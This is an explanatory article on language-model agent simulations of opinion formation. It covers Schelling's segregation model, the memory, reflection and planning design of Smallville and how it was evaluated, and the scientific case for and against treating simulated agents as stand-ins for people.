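# Simulating how groups form opinions with language-model agents

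## What a simulated society of language-model agents is

A simulated society of language-model agents is a computer program that runs fictional characters, uses a large language model to write what each of them says, and passes those words from one character to the next over many rounds. Researchers keep the resulting text, and usually some numbers drawn from it, as a record of how opinions spread, how conventions form or how a population splits into camps. The method grew out of agent-based modelling, a branch of social science in which researchers have simulated simple rule-following agents for about half a century. The best-known example is Smallville, a virtual town of 25 characters that Joon Sung Park and colleagues presented in 2023. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a Leiden University textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes later platforms that support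 up to a million agents.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network that calculates, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of one. To get a reply, a program picks a probable token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and so on until the reply is complete. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of web pages, books and code, often trillions of tokens. They adjust its parameters Θ so as to maximise

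Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ),

the summed log-probability of each token uᵢ given the k tokens before it.

Pretraining yields a base model, which can continue a sermon or a forum quarrel equally well but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers instil that tendency through instruction tuning, which trains the model further on examples of requests paired with good responses. Preference tuning usually follows. In its standard form, people compare alternative answers, developers fit a second model (the reward model) to those judgements, and they then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the aim as making answers socially acceptable, reducing hate speech and fabrication, and getting the model to follow instructions better. This training gives chatbots their polite, helpful manner. It has drawbacks as well as benefits for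 someone who wants to simulate a quarrel between neighbours, because developers have tried to remove the rudeness that the model needs to play a rude neighbour.

A language model on its own also retains nothing from one call to the next. It works like a mathematical function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a. Each prompt must therefore include whatever a character is supposed to know about itself or its past. The code that assembles these prompts, stores the answers and determines what happens next is called the harness, and a language-model agent is the model and the harness together.

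In a social simulation, the harness starts with a persona, a description of the character that the model must speak as. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gave each agent a name, age, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation and political leaning, plus a line stating its initial belief on the topic. The harness adds a memory to the persona, which is just more text. Chuang and colleagues tried a cumulative memory, which lists every experience in order, and a reflective memory, which the model keeps rewriting into a short summary. The harness then runs a loop in which it builds a prompt from the persona, memory and current situation, sends it to the model, stores the response, and moves on to another agent.

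Often a single model plays every agent. In the main experiments of Chuang and colleagues, the same version of ChatGPT played ten characters in turn, using a separate text record for each one with its own life story. This matters when interpreting agreement among the ten, because they are not separate minds.

### Schelling's checkerboard

Agent-based modelling is much older than language-model agents and does not require language. The modeller gives each agent a state and a few explicit rules, lets the agents interact repeatedly, and observes what the group does. The standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he first presented in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *Models of Segregation* (1969), and then described at length in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971).

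Schelling scattered 138 counters of two kinds at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. A counter stayed in place if at least half of the counters on the eight squares around it were of its own kind. Otherwise, it moved to the nearest empty square where this condition held. At the start, 43 counters did not meet the condition. Moving them caused others to fail it, and those moved in turn, until every counter met it.

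At the start, an average of 53% of the neighbours of one kind of counter were of its own kind, and 46% for the other. In one run, these shares had risen to about 83% and 80% by the time the counters stopped moving, and the number of counters with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54. The rule for moving did not require this much sorting, since a regular alternation of the two kinds, as on a chessboard, would also have met every counter's requirement. When the rule required only about a third of a counter's neighbours to be of its own kind, there was little sorting.

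Schelling then changed the motive, so that each counter wanted three neighbours of its own kind and was indifferent to how many of the other kind lived nearby. The result looked much the same, and just over 75% of neighbours were of the same kind. Schelling concluded that one usually cannot infer individual motives from the overall pattern. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) notes that the model shows that preferences alone could segregate a city, but not whether they do. Schelling left organised discrimination and income differences out of the model and allowed that both might matter more.

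### Putting a language model in place of the rule

*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for one agent in a standard computer implementation of Schelling's model on a 20 by 20 grid. The ordinary agents compare type labels. The altered agent has a persona with a passion for red or for blue, and receives a sentence from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". The language model has to sort those sentences into similar and different, and the original code does the rest.

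The group behaved the same way in both versions, with the share of contented agents rising from about 0.65 to about 1.0 within 60 steps. Twenty runs took 2 seconds with the rule and 8,917 seconds, about two and a half hours, with the language model. The two smallest models tested had already failed simpler checks. For instance, when playing a lover of red, both classed as similar a neighbour who praised the sky and disparaged fire.

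The unchanged dynamics are weak evidence that the swap is harmless. At the density used, the grid holds roughly 320 agents, so one agent's contentment shifts the overall share by about 0.003, which is far too small to detect with confidence intervals up to 0.1 wide. The task also had a right answer, the one the rule would have given, and opinion simulations rarely have one. For example, there is no correct amount for a retired nurse to change her mind after reading a neighbour's post.

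Researchers use language-model agents despite their drawbacks because hand-written rules leave so much out. In the classic models of opinion dynamics, which study how opinions in a group change as members influence one another, opinions and messages are numbers, and an equation determines how a message changes an opinion. Chuang and colleagues object that this discards the wording of real conversation and most of what makes people differ. Language-model agents can argue, misread and gossip, and they have a great deal of background knowledge about the world. But they are harder to inspect. Anyone with two rolls of coins can replay Schelling's board and examine the rule behind it, whereas the rule behind a language-model agent is spread over billions of parameters, and slight changes in a prompt can alter it.

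A modeller can use language models for some parts of a simulation and fixed rules for the rest. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats how to divide the work between them as a central design question. In its simulation, language models decide only on strategy, such as where to invest or what to regulate, while fixed rules govern the market and scoring.

### One exchange, step by step

An invented example shows what such a study collects. It applies the procedure of Chuang and colleagues to a local election. Opinions on the claim that Ellen Voss would make a good mayor run from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly for). One persona is Karim, a 34-year-old bakery owner who starts at +1. Another is Dorothy, a 67-year-old retired nurse who starts at −1.

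The program picks two agents at random, Karim to write and Dorothy to read. It sends the model a prompt containing Karim's persona, his memory so far and an instruction to post a short message about Voss. The model replies: "Voss is the only candidate who came into the shop and asked what the parking charges would do to us. She has my vote." The program saves this message and builds a second prompt containing Dorothy's persona and memory, Karim's message and a request for her reaction. The model replies: "I still don't trust her on the clinic. But she does listen to people, I'll give her that. I'm less sure than I was."

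The exchange has produced only text so far, so a separate model classifies Dorothy's reaction on the five-point scale. It returns 0, and the program enters this after the −1 in her record. The program also records in Karim's memory that he wrote the message, and in Dorothy's that she read it and what she replied. The next time the program draws Dorothy, her prompt will include this memory, which may affect what the model writes for her. Karim's rating stays at +1 because only the reader's opinion can change in this design.

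Chuang and colleagues ran 100 such steps with ten agents, producing 100 messages, 100 reactions and 100 ratings per run. They then summarized each run by the average of the final ratings (where the group ended up) and their standard deviation (how divided it was).

Other studies build the loop differently, in ways that can affect the results. In *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026), the language model itself returns the agent's new opinion, without a separate classifier. It receives the agent's current opinion, persona, memory and neighbours' posts, and the prompt asks for an opinion consistent with the persona and prior beliefs. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) shows each agent up to ten neighbours' posts at a time and has the model write a short private justification before it posts. It also repeats the agent's assigned starting opinion at every step. Dorothy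 would probably change her opinion less if every prompt stated that she is against Voss.

### What the record contains

Dorothy's 0 is a stated opinion, which is the answer or rating an agent produces when a program asks for one. Calling it a stated opinion does not imply that the agent believes it. Here, one model wrote a sentence in character as Dorothy, and another model classified that sentence as 0.

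The change may have come from Karim's remark about the parking charges, or this model may write a conciliatory reply to almost any civil message, whichever character it is playing. The second explanation would be a model leaning, an answer that a model tends towards because of its training, whatever persona it receives. Chuang and colleagues found a strong leaning when they had agents discuss false claims, such as that global warming is a conspiracy. The agents' opinions were at first spread evenly over the scale, with an average of 0. After 100 steps, the average across 15 topics was −1.33. The agents had drifted towards the scientifically accurate view, including those with personas that should have resisted it. Separating such a leaning from social influence requires a comparison without the influence, so Chuang and colleagues also questioned agents that had personas but never exchanged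 a message.

Suppose that after 100 steps the whole town backs Voss. This might be an emergent pattern, a regularity at the level of the group that arises from local interactions and that nobody instructed any agent to produce. Schelling's clusters qualify because the rule refers only to a counter's own neighbours. Emergence is harder to establish with language models, because the outcome may already be in the prompt or the training data. Chuang and colleagues, for example, told agents to dismiss whatever contradicted their beliefs, and the groups then stayed divided. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that when agents settle on a norm, it can be unclear whether the norm arose between them or the model retrieved it from the human writing it had learned from.

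The election study gives its agents a task, since every prompt requires a message or a reaction about Voss. An objective-less study gives agents no task or goal and records what they do. Its version of the town would put Karim and Dorothy on the same street and record whether the election came up. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the difference as one of degree, because someone still has to write the personas and set up the town. They also warn that a small variation in one agent can change the course of the whole run when the setting is this loose, so even a striking run is a poor basis for a general statement if it is the only one.

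Any of these results can support two different claims. One is about people, for example that retired nurses who distrust a candidate soften when a shopkeeper vouches for her. Simulations alone can't establish this, however many are run, because it requires evidence from actual voters. The other is about AI agents, for example that agents running on this model soften when they read one another's posts. Repeated runs can test this directly, and a leaning in the model, which undermines the claim about people, is part of the finding here. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, argue for studying agents in their own right, through systematic observation and experiment on what they do in a given setting. Such research is useful wherever AI agents already write to each other, whether or not they resemble people. But a finding about one model needs to be checked with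 other models and other prompts before it can be extended to language-model agents in general.

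## Generative Agents, a town of 25 characters

Smallville began as a project in human-computer interaction, the field that designs and studies software for people to use. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) wanted characters for games, rehearsal exercises and early design work that an onlooker would find convincing over days as well as in a single reply. Game developers had mostly written such behaviour by hand, as rules for what a character does in each situation. To have a town hold a Valentine's Day party, a developer would have had to script tens of characters, whereas the Smallville researchers only had to tell one character that she wanted to give a party.

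### The town and the model behind it

The town is a two-dimensional game map with a café, a bar, a park, a college, shops and houses. Park and colleagues wrote a paragraph describing each of the 25 characters. According to his paragraph, John Lin runs a pharmacy, loves to help people, and lives with his wife Mei and their son Eddy. He likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each piece as one of John's first memories.

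The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT generates the behavior of every character. At each time step, the game server collects what is within a character's range of sight and passes it on as sentences, such as "The refrigerator is empty". The model returns a sentence about what the character is doing, which the program turns into movement on the map and a few emojis above the character's head. To place an action, the program prompts the model to choose a building the character knows, then a room, then an object. When Isabella Rodriguez, who runs Hobbs Cafe, makes an espresso, another call to the model determines that the coffee machine is now brewing. Users can also change the state of objects. If a user sets Isabella's stove to "burning", she turns it off and makes her breakfast again.

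The town is hard to describe without saying that its characters notice, invite and decide. Park and colleagues use such verbs throughout, and explain in a footnote that they are shorthand. They compare the agents to animated Disney characters, whose behaviour is meant to be believable but does not imply genuine agency.

### Choosing what a character remembers

A character soon collects more memories than fit in one GPT-3.5 prompt, and a long list of trivia also distracts the model. Summarizing all the memories works badly. When Isabella was asked about her passions with such a summary in the prompt, she talked about collaborating on events and keeping the café clean. When the prompt contained a few relevant memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events like the party.

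The program therefore stores every memory in a list called the memory stream and selects a few for each prompt. Each entry has a description in plain English, the time it was created and the time it was last used. Most entries are observations, which are things the character did or saw. Whenever the model has to write something for a character, the program scores the entries against the current situation, which serves as the query.

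The score has three parts. The first is recency, which falls by half a percent for every game hour h since the program last retrieved the entry:

recency = 0.995^h

The second is importance, a whole number from 1 to 10. The program asks the language model for this number when it creates the entry, giving brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. The model gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8. The third part is relevance. The program converts the entry and the query into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that point in similar directions when two texts have similar meanings. It then takes the cosine of the angle between the entry's list m and the query's list q:

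relevance = (m · q) / (|m| |q|)

These parts have different scales, so the program rescales each to run from 0 for the lowest entry to 1 for the highest. It then adds the three with equal weight and fills the prompt with the highest-scoring entries.

Dorothy, the retired nurse in the invented mayoral election, can show how this works. Suppose Karim asks her whether she will vote for Ellen Voss. Her memory stream holds four entries, and the prompt has room for two. All the numbers are invented.

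| Dorothy's memory | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity to the question | Recency + importance + relevance, rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karim said Voss had asked him about the parking charges | 24 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 + 0.43 + 1.00 = 2.26 |
| Her sister broke a hip | 48 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.67 + 1.00 + 0.07 = 1.74 |
| Voss voted to cut the clinic's opening hours | 200 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.00 + 0.86 + 0.80 = 1.66 |
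| She watered the tomatoes | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.00 = 1.00 |

The prompt includes Karim's remark and the broken hip but not Dorothy's main reason for distrusting Voss, so the model may well write a warmer reply than it would have with that reason included. A researcher would then record that her opinion had softened, even though nobody had answered her objection.

The ranking is also fragile, because the rescaling makes each score depend on the other entries. Suppose we add a fifth, trivial memory that is 400 hours old, with an importance of 3 and a similarity of 0.12. It ranks last, but it becomes the new zero for recency. This raises the clinic memory to 1.93 and the hip to only 1.83, so the clinic now gets into the prompt. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency, so one that reaches the prompt today is more likely to be retrieved again tomorrow.

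Other software has adopted this scoring rule, with changes. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, written for an agent-based modelling library, uses the same decay factor and rescaling, but counts age in simulation steps and does not yet compute relevance from embeddings. The broken hip would come first in Dorothy's list whatever Karim asked her if only recency and importance counted. In a case study in the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues, students run one scenario twice and compare how the agents behave. The agents' memory treats all entries equally in one run and is biased towards negative events in the other.

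### Reflection and planning

With only observations in memory, the agents gave shallow answers. When Klaus Mueller, a sociology student in the town, was asked which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with, the model named Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he met often but only in passing. Park and colleagues therefore added a second kind of memory, the reflection, a general conclusion that the model draws from other memories. With reflections, the model chose Maria Lopez, who shares Klaus's interest in research.

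The program adds up the importance ratings of recent events and starts a reflection when the sum passes 150, which happened two or three times a day. It shows the model the character's 100 latest memories and asks for the three most salient questions it could answer from them, such as what Klaus is passionate about. The program retrieves memories relevant to each question, then has the model infer five insights from them and list the memories that support each one. It stores the insights in the memory stream with pointers to the supporting memories. Later reflections can build on earlier ones, so a character ends up with a tree of memories, from single events up to statements like "Klaus is highly dedicated to his research".

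When retrieving memories, the program scores what a character saw and what the model concluded about it in the same way, so a doubtful inference can shape later behaviour as much as a real event can. The program also updates the persona at regular intervals. It searches the memory stream for the character's core traits, current occupation and feelings about recent progress, then has the model summarise the results. Most later prompts begin with that summary.

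Planning keeps characters from repeating activities they have just done. When the model chose each action separately, Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because lunch was plausible each time. In the full design, the model first sketches the day in five to eight parts, using the character's summary and an account of the day before. It then divides each part into hours, and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The plan goes into the memory stream as well.

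Plans can change during the day. At each time step, the program uses the model to check whether the character should carry on or react to what it has just observed. When John sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, the program retrieves what John knows about him, including Eddy's music assignment. The model generates a suggestion that John ask Eddy about the music. The program then rewrites John's plan from that moment on and generates the conversation, basing each line on the speaker's memories and the dialogue so far.

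### What the judges ranked

To test the design, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of a two-day run and had 100 people judge the answers. Each judge watched a replay of one character's life and could read everything in its memory stream. The 25 questions fell into five groups, covering self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections, and included who was running for mayor and what the character would do if its breakfast were burning. For one question from each group, the judge ranked five answers from most to least believable. Four answers came from versions of the program with more or less of the memory switched off. A crowdworker, someone who does small paid tasks online, wrote the fifth in the character's voice.

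Park and colleagues turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players of online games. A higher rating means that a competitor tends to finish ahead of the others.

| Source of the answer | TrueSkill rating |
| --- | --- |
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No access to the memory stream | 21.21 |

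Every pairwise difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without memory. If Park and colleagues used TrueSkill's standard settings, the ratings imply that the full design would beat the version without memory in about 93% of comparisons and the version without reflection in about 70%. They also report that the full design outperformed the version without memory by 8.16 standard deviations. The two are 8.68 rating points apart, so one standard deviation here must be only about one point. It probably measures the uncertainty in the ratings, which shrinks as more judges take part, rather than the much larger variation between individual judgements.

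All the versions answered from the memories that the full design had built up over the two days. Park and colleagues did this to make the answers comparable, and they expect that it made the differences look smaller than they are. The experiment therefore tested how much reflection helps agents answer interview questions, but not how the town would have developed if no agent had ever reflected.

The human condition is a weak baseline. Crowdworkers were paid a small amount to play a fictional character whose history they had to learn from a record, while the program had a detailed memory of everything the character had done. Park and colleagues say that the condition does not represent the best that people could do. The agents' higher score in the table therefore does not show that they are more believable than people.

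In this study, believability means how convincing the judges found an answer given the character's record. No real Klaus exists whose answers could contradict the simulated ones, so a fluent answer that fits the record can rank first even if no sociology student would give it. The format may also favor well-written answers. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that fluency and assertiveness lead human evaluators to overrate a text's quality. The judges also did not have to identify the human-written answer, so *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) separates these rankings from tests of how hard it is to tell model answers from human ones.

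Believability is a sensible measure for a game, because the designer has promised players convincing characters. It becomes a problem when researchers use it to support claims about society. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 simulations with language-model agents and found that many relied solely on subjective assessments of believability. They apply an older standard from simulation research, under which a model's output must be accurate enough for its intended purpose. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) finds that 22 of those 35 papers used believability as their main test. It adds that a convincing agent is a poor guide to situations nobody has observed, because predicting those depends on the agent behaving as it does for the right reasons. Park and colleagues themselves recommended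 that generative agents never replace real human input in studies. In later work, Park and other researchers built agents from interviews with 1,000 people and checked the agents against those people's own answers.

### Two days and a party

In the second evaluation, the whole town ran for two game days, ending on Valentine's Day. Isabella started out intending to give a party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 pm that day, and Sam Moore intending to run for mayor. The characters' opening paragraphs also gave Maria a crush on Klaus and set everyone's job, family and existing friendships. Nobody instructed the characters to spread the news, decorate the café or turn up. Isabella invited friends and customers as she met them. Maria helped her decorate and asked Klaus to go to the party with her, and they both came. The town as a whole had no task, but Isabella and Sam each had a goal, whereas the agents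 in some later worlds are given none.

Park and colleagues call these behaviours emergent, and no line of code specified them. But a reader could still guess much of the plot from the seeds. When a character with a secret crush hears about a Valentine's Day party, inviting the crush is the obvious next step in almost any story the model could have learned from. The number of the 25 characters who would hear of the party is harder to guess from the seeds.

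Park and colleagues measured this by interviewing every agent at the end. The number who knew of Sam's candidacy had risen from 1 to 8, and the number who knew of the party from 1 to 13. For each agent who said yes, the researchers found the conversation in which it had learned the news, confirming that none had made it up. This check would be impossible in a survey of a real town. But an agent that had heard the news would still count as uninformed if retrieval missed the conversation, and retrieval did miss things. Tom, for instance, was unsure whether there was a party, but remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella there.

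Acquaintance spread further than either piece of news. Park and colleagues asked each agent about every other agent and counted a tie when both knew of each other. With E ties among V agents, the density of the network is

2E / (V(V − 1)),

the share of all possible pairs that have a tie. It rose from 0.167 to 0.74. There are 300 possible pairs among 25 agents, so the number of ties grew from about 50 to about 222, and the average agent went from 4 acquaintances to nearly 18. Few people meet 14 neighbours in two days. Of the 453 answers about other agents, six were fabrications.

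Twelve agents besides Isabella knew about the party, and five of them came. The researchers interviewed the other seven. Three gave reasons for not coming. Rajiv, a painter, was busy with an upcoming show, for example. The remaining four expressed interest but had not planned to go. They may have missed the party because an agent only went if the event made it into its plan for the day, though the result resembles ordinary human unreliability.

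These results come from a single run, which took several days and cost thousands of dollars, so the figure of 13 may be due to chance. *Infected Smallville* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later ran the same town three times with a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini. By the start of the party, 13, 12 and 13 agents knew about it, and 8, 6 and 8 attended. In three matching runs, the agents read an article about a swine flu outbreak the evening before the party, and average attendance fell to 1.33.

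The reruns make it much less likely that the invitation spread by chance. But they used the same characters, map and seeds, so they show only that this town behaves consistently. The reruns also required repairs to the original program. Choi and colleagues found that the model's replies were often invalid, in which case the program could fall back on a hard-coded action such as visiting the park. The yes-or-no decision to start a conversation changed with small variations in the prompt, so the researchers replaced it with a score that the program converts into a probability. The original interviews often left out critical information. Because the model and several parts of the program changed together, it is unclear why more agents attended than in 2023.

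Much of the design may be unnecessary for reproducing the headline figures. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reduced the party to two decisions, whether to tell an acquaintance and whether to go. It estimated the probability of each from the language model DeepSeek's answers, then simulated the news spreading over an artificial network of 25 people. With about six acquaintances each, an average of 11.4 people heard of the party and 4.5 attended, close to the original 13 and 5. But the number who heard rose from about 7 with four acquaintances each to about 19 with ten, and when every informed agent could talk to everyone, the news reached all 25. The density figures from Smallville imply four acquaintances per agent at the start and almost 18 at the end, so no fixed network of this kind quite matches the town. The spread therefore depends heavily on who meets whom, and explaining it requires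 the contact network at least as much as the characters' inner lives.

### How opinions formed in the town

Park and colleagues report that some characters supported Sam's candidacy while others stayed undecided. They measured who knew about the candidacy but not who supported it, so the evidence on opinions consists of quoted conversations.

Tom appears in three of these. He tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam and thinks Sam is out of touch with the community. He tells John that Sam has been working hard in the community and has a good chance. John tells a user posing as a reporter that he, Tom and their friend Yuriko have all agreed to vote for Sam because they like his platform. When Sam tells Tom about his candidacy, he mentions his experience in local politics and his wish to bring new ideas, but no policy. The conversations are separate illustrations, so they may come from different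 moments or different runs, and Tom may have changed his mind. Or Tom may have had no settled opinion, and the model may have written a new one each time from whichever memories the program retrieved.

John's support for Sam came partly from his opening paragraph, which described Sam as a kind man. Users could also give a character an opinion more directly by speaking as its "inner voice". When a user speaking as John's inner voice told him that he was going to run against Sam, John decided to run and told his wife and son.

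Isabella showed the clearest change of opinion, which Park and colleagues list among the errors. Other characters suggested additions to her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. These did not fit her interests, but she rarely said no. By the end, when asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Klaus's interview may contain a similar case, which Park and colleagues do not discuss. He is described as a sociology student researching gentrification, yet he says he is inspired by local politics, medication development and mathematical patterns in nature. He seems to have picked up these interests from his neighbours.

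Park and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning made the agents too cooperative. The same training would explain why Mei speaks so formally to her husband, ending their conversations by saying that it was good talking to him as always. Excessive cooperation also appears with models other than GPT-3.5. In *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel that uses Qwen models, agents hardly ever turned down proposals from friends or family, even though they had different personalities and preferences.

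The memory design may also have contributed. Every suggestion Isabella heard went into her memory stream. If the program retrieved one when it rebuilt her summary, a guest's hobby could become part of her persona, and playing her as a lover of literature would then be correct. Real people also take up their friends' interests, so the drift alone does not prove a fault. It is more suspicious that she agreed to nearly everything. Two further runs could help separate the explanations. One would keep each character's summary fixed, to see how much of the drift comes from the memory design. The other would use a base model, which has had no instruction tuning, to see whether Isabella starts to refuse suggestions.

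## The case for simulating opinion and culture with language models

Park and colleagues built Smallville to be convincing, and they advised designers never to substitute its agents for people. Two years later, Michael Bernstein, who had worked on Smallville, co-wrote *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025). He and his coauthors want simulations accurate and verifiable enough for researchers to use the output as if it were data from human subjects.

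Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that the method has produced limited results so far and that few social scientists have adopted it, but they argue that researchers can overcome the five obstacles in its way. Models give answers that are too uniform, misjudge particular social groups, and tend towards answers that please the user. They may also reach human-looking answers through reasoning unlike any human's, or fail on people and questions that social scientists have rarely studied. For the first three problems, Anthis and colleagues suggest putting long interviews with real people into the prompt, training models further on social science data, or asking a model to predict answers as an expert instead of playing the respondent. They offer less for the last two, mostly calling for better theory and repeated testing as models improve.

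### Words in place of numbers

In one of the simplest models of opinion dynamics, a listener with opinion x who hears a speaker with opinion y moves a fixed fraction μ of the distance between them:

x′ = x + μ(y − x)

With μ = 0.25, Dorothy at −1 moves to −0.5 after hearing from Karim at +1, whether he explained Voss's stand on parking or only said her name. A language-model Dorothy can accept the point about parking and keep her grievance about the clinic. Van Duijn and colleagues add that a researcher can read such an exchange step by step. This is useful when the research question concerns wording, such as when a campaign wants to know whether an anecdote about a bakery persuades better than a table of parking revenue. Adjusting μ can't settle that question, because the numerical model leaves out what the agents say.

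The drawback is that the simulation relies on many assumptions that nobody wrote down. Dorothy's persona does not state whether she drives, how she reacts to being contradicted or what she thinks of shopkeepers, so the model supplies these details. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, point out that many different decision rules could produce equally plausible text, and that models tend to fill the gaps with stereotypes.

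Li and Tao also object that conversation alone leaves out the ranking algorithm, which determines who sees Karim's post on a real platform. If agents only exchange messages, the simulation has no ranking to alter, so a researcher who wants to study a new algorithm may end up writing its supposed effect into the prompts. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues more generally that natural language appears to fix the limited realism of older models but does not automatically solve their other problems. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) warns that these agents can obscure the mechanisms behind a theory, but argues that researchers could still use them to build theory if they learn to inspect and modify the model's internal workings.

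### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can rerun a simulated election with a single remark removed, as often as their budget allows, which they can't do with a real one. They can also run trials that would be unethical or impossible with people. Van Duijn and colleagues list simulations of inflammatory messages, universal basic income and hurricanes. They also describe a misinformation experiment in which labelling posts with accuracy scores and blocking particular influencers reduced the spread, while encouraging comments made no significant difference.

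This argument assumes that changing one thing in the prompt changes only one thing in the simulated world. Gui and Toubia (2023) tested this assumption in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They offered GPT-4o-mini 40 supermarket products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the usual price, and collected 50 answers per price. About 1,000 Americans answered similar questions. The people bought less as the price rose, but the simulated shoppers bought most at middling prices and less at low and high prices, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

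The reason became clearer when they had the model fill in the background. A higher price today came with a higher price at the last purchase, a dearer competing product and a later expiry date. Write u for everything the prompt leaves open. The share of simulated shoppers who buy at price p is then

P(buy | p) = Σᵤ P(buy | p, u) · P(u | p).

In a trial with people, the researcher assigns prices at random, so the mix of backgrounds, P(u | p), is the same at every price, and any systematic difference in buying comes from the price. In the simulation, the model generates the background from a prompt that already includes the price, so the mix of backgrounds changes with the price. A researcher who raises the parking charge in Karim's prompt from one dollar an hour to five may, without noticing, also cause the model to place him in a bigger city.

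Adding demographic details to the prompt improved the simulated demand curve but did not fully correct it. When the prompt included details such as a competitor's price, the model gave them more weight than an ordinary shopper would. Describing the experiment's design in the prompt worked better, and it helped with every model Gui and Toubia tried.

Running the simulation more times does not reduce an error of this kind. Suppose the simulated change in Dorothy's opinion is wrong by 0.3 points on average and varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1. After 25 runs the standard error is 1/√25 = 0.2, so a 95% confidence interval may still include the true value. After 2,500 runs the standard error is 0.02, and the interval will almost certainly exclude the true value, which makes the researcher very confident in a wrong figure.

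Runs can also be too similar to be worth repeating. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which a player names a number from 11 to 20, receives that many points, and gets 20 more if the number is exactly one below the opponent's. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17. The language models in that study almost always chose 19 or 20, so running a thousand games instead of ten would have added little information.

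### Many cultures in one model

Language models are trained on text from a vast number of writers, so a model given a persona might express the outlook of a Cairo shopkeeper as readily as that of a Boston student. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* describes the "tantalizing promise" that the model may already contain the distribution of human attitudes, which a modeller would otherwise have to piece together from surveys and published studies.

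Some evidence supports using language models to simulate culture. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which prompts inspired by anthropology brought a model's answers closer to local values in Arabic and English scenarios. They also cite a test of everyday cultural knowledge in which models did best in the local language when the culture was well documented, but did better in English for other cultures. Models may have learned about those other cultures largely from what English speakers write about them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports a result consistent with this explanation. Models prompted to answer as members of a demographic group gave answers closer to what outsiders expect of the group than to what its members say about themselves.

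Language models tend to give unusual answers too rarely, even when they get the typical answer right. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, call this the "average persona". In one number-guessing game, GPT-4 reproduced people's favourite choices, 33, 50 and 66, but picked the numbers in between much less often than people did. Wu and colleagues defend simulation within limits, and they see this lack of variety as the main limit. If everyone in a town reacts alike, a modeller can often calculate the outcome without simulating anything.

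*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) compared 85 models that shared an architecture and a body of training text but differed in computing power. Models with more computing power made steadily smaller errors in predicting survey answers in 17 countries and territories, choices in psychology experiments, and how Americans in a long-running study would answer its next round. In a second comparison, of 35 existing models with up to 70 billion parameters, accuracy improved more slowly for populations that English web text represents poorly. Scale did not help at all in predicting some human habits, such as aversion to risk. Scale therefore helps least with the cultures that researchers can't easily survey, where a simulation would be most useful. The tests also put multiple-choice questions to one model at a time, so they don't show whether conversations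 among many agents become more lifelike too.

### Four purposes, four kinds of evidence

The last argument is that AI agents deserve study in their own right, whether or not they resemble people. Zhang and colleagues add that inspecting the model alone is not enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its memory, its tools and the other agents it meets. The common objection that simulated people have nothing at stake is also much weaker here, because this argument does not treat the agents as people. But a persona in an invented town differs from an AI purchasing agent with a budget and an employer, and results from the town apply to purchasing agents only as far as the two set-ups match.

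*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of this research, separates four purposes that studies often treat as one. The table applies them to the mayoral election.

| Purpose | Example | Evidence it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing what AI agents do spontaneously | Do agents gossip about Voss when no prompt mentions gossip? | Neutral prompts that do not give away the aim, and human data if the study calls the behaviour human-like |
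| Using agents as stand-ins for people | Does a shopkeeper's endorsement soften distrustful voters? | Varied agents, a change that affects only the factor under study, and a comparison with real voters |
| Engineering a society to behave in a set way | Can instructions keep the debate civil? | How often the behaviour appears with and without the instructions, including in situations the designer did not plan for |
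| Describing AI societies of any kind | How do 25 agents running on this model divide over Voss? | Repeated runs with the model and prompts on record, and other models before any general claim |

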